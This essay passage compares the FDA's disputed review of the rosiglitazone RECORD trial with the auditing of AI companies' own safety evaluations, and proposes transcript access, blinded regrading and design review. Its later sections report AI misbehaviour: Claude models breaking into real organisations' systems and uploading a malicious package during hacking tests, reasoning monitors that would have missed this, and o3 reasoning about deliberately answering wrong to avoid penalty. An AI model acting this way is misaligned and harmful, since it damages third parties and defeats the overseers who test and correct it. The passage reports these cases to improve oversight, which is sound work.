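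Although Marciniak was isolated at the FDA, he had some support there for his criticism of the trial's design. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia Trial* (2013) quotes an FDA reviewer who thought Duke had left "no stone" unturned on deaths but that RECORD's design "irreparably hampers" any definitive finding about heart risk. Karen Mahoney, who rejected Marciniak's charges of misconduct, called his assessment of the design "useful and objective".

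Marciniak went further than the data when he told the committee that RECORD "suggests that rosiglitazone increases the risk for MI" (Healio, *FDA panel in favor of modifying restrictions on Avandia*, 2013). Duke estimated that the risk of heart attacks was 13 per cent higher on rosiglitazone, but the confidence interval was so wide that this is only very weak evidence that the drug causes them. Marciniak had stronger evidence about heart failure, which the trial had already linked to the drug.

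Marciniak also attacked people and institutions in his memoranda. He wrote that the name Anil Potti should be enough to show that Duke was a poor choice for confirming the integrity of research. Potti was a disgraced Duke researcher, but he had no connection with the institute that did the recount. Marciniak also cited the institute's part in two disputed drug trials, ARISTOTLE and PLATO. Problems in those trials might have justified closer inspection, but they could not show that anyone had misjudged a heart attack in RECORD.

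Three senior FDA officials replied on 14 May: Norman Stockbridge, who directed Marciniak's division; Ellis Unger, who had disagreed with him in 2010; and Unger's deputy, Robert Temple. They wrote that Marciniak's supervisors had not assigned the memoranda, that the division responsible for diabetes drugs had not asked for them, and that he had filed them without seeking supervisory review. They defended his right to dissent but called his language "unprofessional" and objected to his insults to FDA staff, including the reviewer Preston Dunnmon. They thought he was treating everyone involved as unreliable because of contracts or faults in unrelated matters.

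The officials had good reason to complain about the insults. Whether the memoranda were assigned affects their standing as FDA opinion, but not whether their arguments are correct. On the evidence, the three officials found no cardiovascular "signal" of concern in RECORD and called the figures on deaths reassuring. Mahoney added that inspectors had concentrated on the cases Marciniak supplied and had found no misconduct or fraud. She also again criticized his blinding, saying that he had discussed individual patients and their treatments openly from the earliest meetings.

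### Who sat on the committee, and how it voted

Before the advisers met on 5 and 6 June, Nissen accused the FDA of choosing a committee that would "whitewash" its past decisions. He complained that respected members of the 2010 committee would not take part and that the agency had refused him a full presentation, offering five minutes in the public session instead. *Spinning RECORD* (Husten, 2013) quotes the FDA's reply about the presentation, which was that its staff had reviewed his proposed topics and decided that other speakers would cover them.

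That did not answer the complaint about membership. By NEJM's rough count, 16 of the 33 members from 2010 were absent, and most of the 16 had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. But 22 of all 33 had voted that way, so 16 members chosen at random would have included about 11 who did. The count fits a stacked committee and an ordinary change of membership equally well.

Of the 26 members, 13 voted to modify the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw rosiglitazone. Twelve of the 13 who chose modification wanted looser rules, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013), so 19 members favoured easier access. All of them said they could not completely rule out a risk because RECORD was open-label, but they thought the risk was small. Mahaffey conceded under questioning that the trial did not provide strong evidence of safety, as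 NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel Backs Looser Restrictions on Avandia* (2013) reported.

The recount had mainly eased fears that misconduct or incompetence had ruined the trial. Dale Hammerschmidt, who voted to modify the restrictions, told Perrone that the reanalysis had "considerably reassured" him about the size of the risk. Members also thought the restrictions were severe. About 3,000 Americans were still taking rosiglitazone. The Hospitalist's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* cited GSK's figure of four pharmacies dispensing the drug, down from about 55,000 before the REMS.

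### The end of the restrictions

On 25 November 2013 the FDA announced it was lifting the limits on who could prescribe, dispense and receive rosiglitazone. Janet Woodcock explained that "our level of concern is considerably reduced", in a statement carried by the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The agency kept a smaller REMS that required manufacturers to offer doctors training about the heart risks. Its review staff had preferred to end it in an internal poll, according to Citeline's *FDA Polled Review Staff On Avandia REMS Changes*.

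The FDA ended the REMS on 16 December 2015, saying that manufacturers had provided the training and that continued monitoring had identified no new pertinent safety information. The agency could not have learned much from monitoring so few patients. At RECORD's rate, 3,000 people would have about 16 heart attacks a year, and a 13 per cent increase would add two.

In 2013 the agency found that the data "did not demonstrate an increased risk" of heart attack compared with the older drugs, which matches Duke's result. This is a weaker claim than saying the data had excluded an increase, which they had not.

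### The patient-level meta-analysis

More evidence came from GSK's other trials after the company opened much of its patient-level data to outside researchers. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, requested data from 59 trials and found 33 that met their criteria, all randomised and lasting at least 24 weeks, with 21,156 patients in total. They identified heart attacks, heart failure and deaths from the coded adverse event reports. They left RECORD out of the main analysis because part of its follow-up was observational, and included it in separate calculations.

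The odds of having any of these events were 30 to 40 per cent higher on rosiglitazone, depending on the statistical method, and the increase was statistically significant. Heart failure, for which the odds were 50 to 60 per cent higher, probably accounted for most of this. The odds of a heart attack were around 20 per cent higher, but that increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers added about a hundred trials for which they had only summary results, the estimated increase for heart attacks fell to roughly 10 per cent and was still not statistically significant.

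These estimates for heart attacks are close to Duke's 13 per cent and well below the 43 per cent in Nissen and Wolski's 2007 meta-analysis. They make a large increase in heart attacks less likely but do not rule out a moderate one. Many of the trials were short and had few events, so they could not replace the blinded comparison that the FDA had halted.

Wallach and colleagues also compared the patient-level data with the summaries that earlier meta-analyses had used. The patient-level data contained more heart attacks and fewer cardiovascular deaths. In their conclusion, which MedicalBrief reprinted, they suggested that meta-analyses of safety might need patient-level data. A coded adverse event report may describe an event that no committee would have confirmed, so the higher count of heart attacks does not prove concealment. But a researcher working from the summaries could not have checked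 which explanation was right.

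## What the case implies for audits of AI developers' own safety evaluations

Most readers of an AI company's safety results are in the position of a researcher who has only a drug trial's summary tables. The company runs a safety evaluation on its own model to test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It grades the results and publishes a few percentages in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

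### From test run to published number

Many of these tests now involve agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser and act over many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides a test run into inputs (the task, rules and tools), execution and outputs. During execution, the model writes out some reasoning, takes an action, receives the result and continues, sometimes for thousands of steps. A grader then scores the final output. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the output with a stored answer, or another language model that applies written criteria. The transcript records the whole run. The developer averages the grades from many runs to get the published rate.

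A grade can hide what a model did. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem through a loophole it found in the airline's policy, and the test counted this as a failure.

Unsafe behaviour can drop out of this process at the same three stages as a heart attack in RECORD.

| Stage | RECORD | AI safety evaluation | Can regrading recover the loss? |
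|---|---|---|---|
| Ascertainment | The doctor orders no blood test | The test never brings out the behaviour | No |
| Referral | The site does not report an admission | The grader does not flag a passage in the transcript | Yes, if someone searches the full transcripts |
| Adjudication | The committee rejects a real heart attack | A reviewer classes an unsafe act as harmless | Yes, if the definition is clear |

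Suppose a model would act unsafely in 20 of every 1,000 real tasks of some kind, but in only 12 of 1,000 test runs. The grader flags nine of the 12, and staff dismiss three of the nine as harmless, so the system card reports a rate of 0.6 per cent. Perfect regrading would raise that to 1.2 per cent, still below the 2 per cent rate in real tasks.

AI tests are also more vulnerable to ordinary carelessness than RECORD, which compared two groups. A developer that publishes an absolute failure rate has no control group, so any failures the grader misses make the model look safer, even if it misses them at random. The missed failures cancel out only if the developer compares two models on the same test and the grader misses the same share of failures for each.

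### What rereading transcripts has changed

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used a language-model tool to search transcripts from four of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, an agent had found the answers online instead of working them out. Some agents in the customer-service test booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers discarded the results of one ready-made agent after finding real test questions among its worked examples.

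Kirgis and colleagues, an overlapping team, looked more closely at the customer-service test, τ-Bench Airline. In each of its 50 tasks, a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow the airline's written policy. The team tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score estimates the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. If an agent succeeded in *c* of its *n* runs at a task, its score for that task is C(*c*,5)/C(*n*,5), the proportion of sets of five runs in which every run succeeded. The measure is demanding because an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time.

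Language-model judges read each transcript and the stored answer, but not the original grade, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and found 25 of the 50 defective. Nine had stored answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. This implies an average of about 1.6 per cent on the defective tasks, so they provided almost no information about the agents.

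τ-Bench measures usefulness, where a low score embarrasses the developer. In a test of dangerous abilities the same fault would be reassuring. If half the tasks in a hacking test were impossible, the published score would be half what the model could achieve on a sound test.

The rereading shares a weakness with Marciniak's review, which drew mostly on disputed files. The researchers built their criteria by studying tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find runs wrongly marked as failures than runs wrongly marked as successes. The corrected score may be somewhat too high.

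They also examined 13 of the sound tasks, in which the customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's longer review, published in September, describes failures at each of the three stages.

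Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems and that mixed signs it was simulated with signs it was real.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

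Anthropic also changed its judgement of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models discounted evidence that it was real and acted recklessly. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed this incident, because they accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

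Anthropic published all this against its own interest, which is a reason not to assume that developers will hide whatever they find. But the overlooked transcripts were discovered only because staff had to prepare files for an outsider.

### Access, sampling and blinding

The clearest lesson from RECORD is that an auditor needs the raw records. For an AI test, these are the transcripts, the instructions to the model, and the grader's criteria and decisions.

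Companies have reasonable objections to publishing transcripts, which can contain trade secrets, personal data or a working method of attack. Later models may also train on any test questions that become public. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. Similarly, the FDA can read patient files without publishing them.

Auditors will also have too much to read, so they will have to rely on language models, which make their own mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding a specified behaviour in a transcript is far easier than carrying out the task. Their answer is convincing when the behaviour is deleting a database, but less so when it is making a misleading argument, as Anthropic's experience with its monitors showed.

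The auditor should also choose the transcripts and draw some of them at random. The auditor can estimate how much the grader misses from a random sample of the runs it passed as safe. If 300 such transcripts contain no missed case, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the passed runs are missed cases. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 clean transcripts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

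Random reading is a poor way to find rare, serious incidents, however. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six runs, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. An auditor would have to read about 55,000 of those transcripts at random, or 39 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Auditors therefore need targeted searches to find such incidents, and can use the random sample to check the grader.

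Whoever regrades a transcript should not know the original grade or, ideally, which company's model produced it. Someone else should do the redaction, since one of the stronger criticisms of Marciniak's review was that he blacked out his own files. The agent's instructions should stay visible, because a grader needs them to tell whether the agent broke a rule. The remaining content may still identify the model. Hiding the original grade is easy, so an auditor can insist on that and hide the model's identity where practical. Neither measure corrects an error that both graders share, which is a real risk if both are versions of the same language model.

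### Custody, payment and dissent

Duke worked from files that GSK had redacted and sent, so it could not rule out that some were missing. An AI developer could avoid this doubt by having its test software send the auditor each transcript as the run ends. If a leak would be too dangerous, the software could instead send a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the transcript. Changing a single character of the transcript would change the code, so the auditor could later check the transcript against it.

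Direct custody adds cost and security risk, and nobody showed that GSK had withheld anything from Duke. The stronger argument for direct custody is Anthropic's overlooked transcripts, which were more likely missed through an honest mistake about which files belonged in the search. Such mistakes would be easier to catch if the auditor held a complete register of runs.

RECORD offers only limited support for independent payment. GSK paid for a recount that supported its position, but no one identified a verdict that the money had changed. It is still sensible to agree the fee in advance and to bar the developer from ending the contract over an unwelcome finding, though the auditor may still be influenced by the hope of next year's contract. A regulator could instead assign auditors and charge developers a levy, but this would need legislation and might produce auditors with less expertise.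 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, covers the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives in an appendix.

An auditor who disagrees with colleagues should be able to publish the disagreement. The FDA released Marciniak's memorandum before the 2010 meeting, although senior colleagues disagreed with him, and the recount followed. An audit contract could let any member of the team attach a signed dissent, with the developer's reply beside it. Marciniak's later memoranda show a risk of this, because in them he insulted colleagues and brought in an irrelevant scandal. A right of reply would only partly limit the damage from a dissent like that. A dissent about a hacking test might also expose a weakness that attackers could use, and that part would have to stay confidential.

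### Reviewing the test before it runs

The most valuable check on RECORD would have been a review of the protocol before the first patient enrolled, because every later review had to work with the files that the design produced.

The tests behind the Anthropic incidents were also flawed, although the one partner that built them all was independent of Anthropic. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. A reviewer could have caught both problems by trying the connection and reading the prompts.

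A quick, confidential review by a few outsiders would largely address two objections developers may raise: prior approval would slow down work that changes from week to week, and a widely known test is easier to train for. An arrangement in which only the companies know the method is harder to defend, because independent critics could not point out flaws in the design. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the government would share its plan for vetting new models only with a select group of companies.

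Design review matters most when a model can recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when tested will produce clean transcripts, and adding more blinded graders won't reveal the problem. RECORD's blinded committee faced a similar problem, because the trial's open-label design could bias the case records before the committee saw them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" on physics questions to avoid being penalised for doing too well.

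The bias can run in either direction, as it could with RECORD's doctors. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test may therefore overstate the harm they would do to a real system.

### Where drug trials and AI tests differ

AI auditors can often run a test again, which is a large advantage. Nobody could have put 4,447 patients through RECORD a second time, whereas the runs in Kapoor and colleagues' study cost less than $2 each on average. Auditors can also change the conditions. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such reruns partly repair a failure of ascertainment,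 which Duke could not do. But a rerun that the model also recognises as a test repeats the original fault. Auditors also need the exact version of the model, and Kapoor and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace a model without notice and keep the same name.

The FDA had more legal power than an auditor working under contract, because it could compel GSK to act. The auditor sees only what the contract allows and, if the developer refuses a request, can do little more than resign or complain.

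Medicine also had an agreed definition of a heart attack, and Duke's panel reached nearly the same verdicts when it judged a sample of cases again. "Unsafe behaviour" has no such definition, and Anthropic described its own ratings of the incidents as subjective. RECORD's causes of death may be a closer comparison, because the two committees disagreed in about a fifth of cases. AI auditors would do well to write their definitions before they read the transcripts, have two people grade each case and publish how often the graders disagree.

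Finally, rosiglitazone was the same molecule in 2013 as in 2001, so the results of a slow recount still applied to the drug on sale. AI models, however, change within months. When Anthropic published its September review, it could already compare Mythos 5 with two newer models. In one recreated hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer two misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. An audit as slow as Duke's would cover models that few people still used. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for continuous assurance instead of a single inspection.

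### Audits in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement, although Trump called it morally binding.

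The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company could hire an auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The companies promise only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

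An audit of controls is more like the FDA's inspection of RECORD's sites than Duke's recount. That inspection could easily have missed a few uncounted heart attacks. An AI developer could likewise have working monitors and a diligent internal team and still publish a misleading rate because its grader missed something. As Mascellino and Stan describe them, the commitments let the companies choose the auditor and don't specify which records the auditor sees, who selects those records or whether the auditor may publish a disagreement. The contracts could still settle these points, which will matter more than when the auditor is hired.

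Anthropic's agreement with METR over the four incidents gives more access. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and any extension needs both sides' consent, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute the company's interpretation of it. But METR is investigating known incidents on terms that Anthropic accepted voluntarily, not carrying out a routine audit of the figures in a system card.

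Legislation could make auditors' access less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft for the US House of Representatives, includes provisions on independent verification and whistleblower protection. To give auditors the kind of access the FDA had in 2010, a law would have to entitle them to the transcripts themselves, including those the developer had not thought to search.
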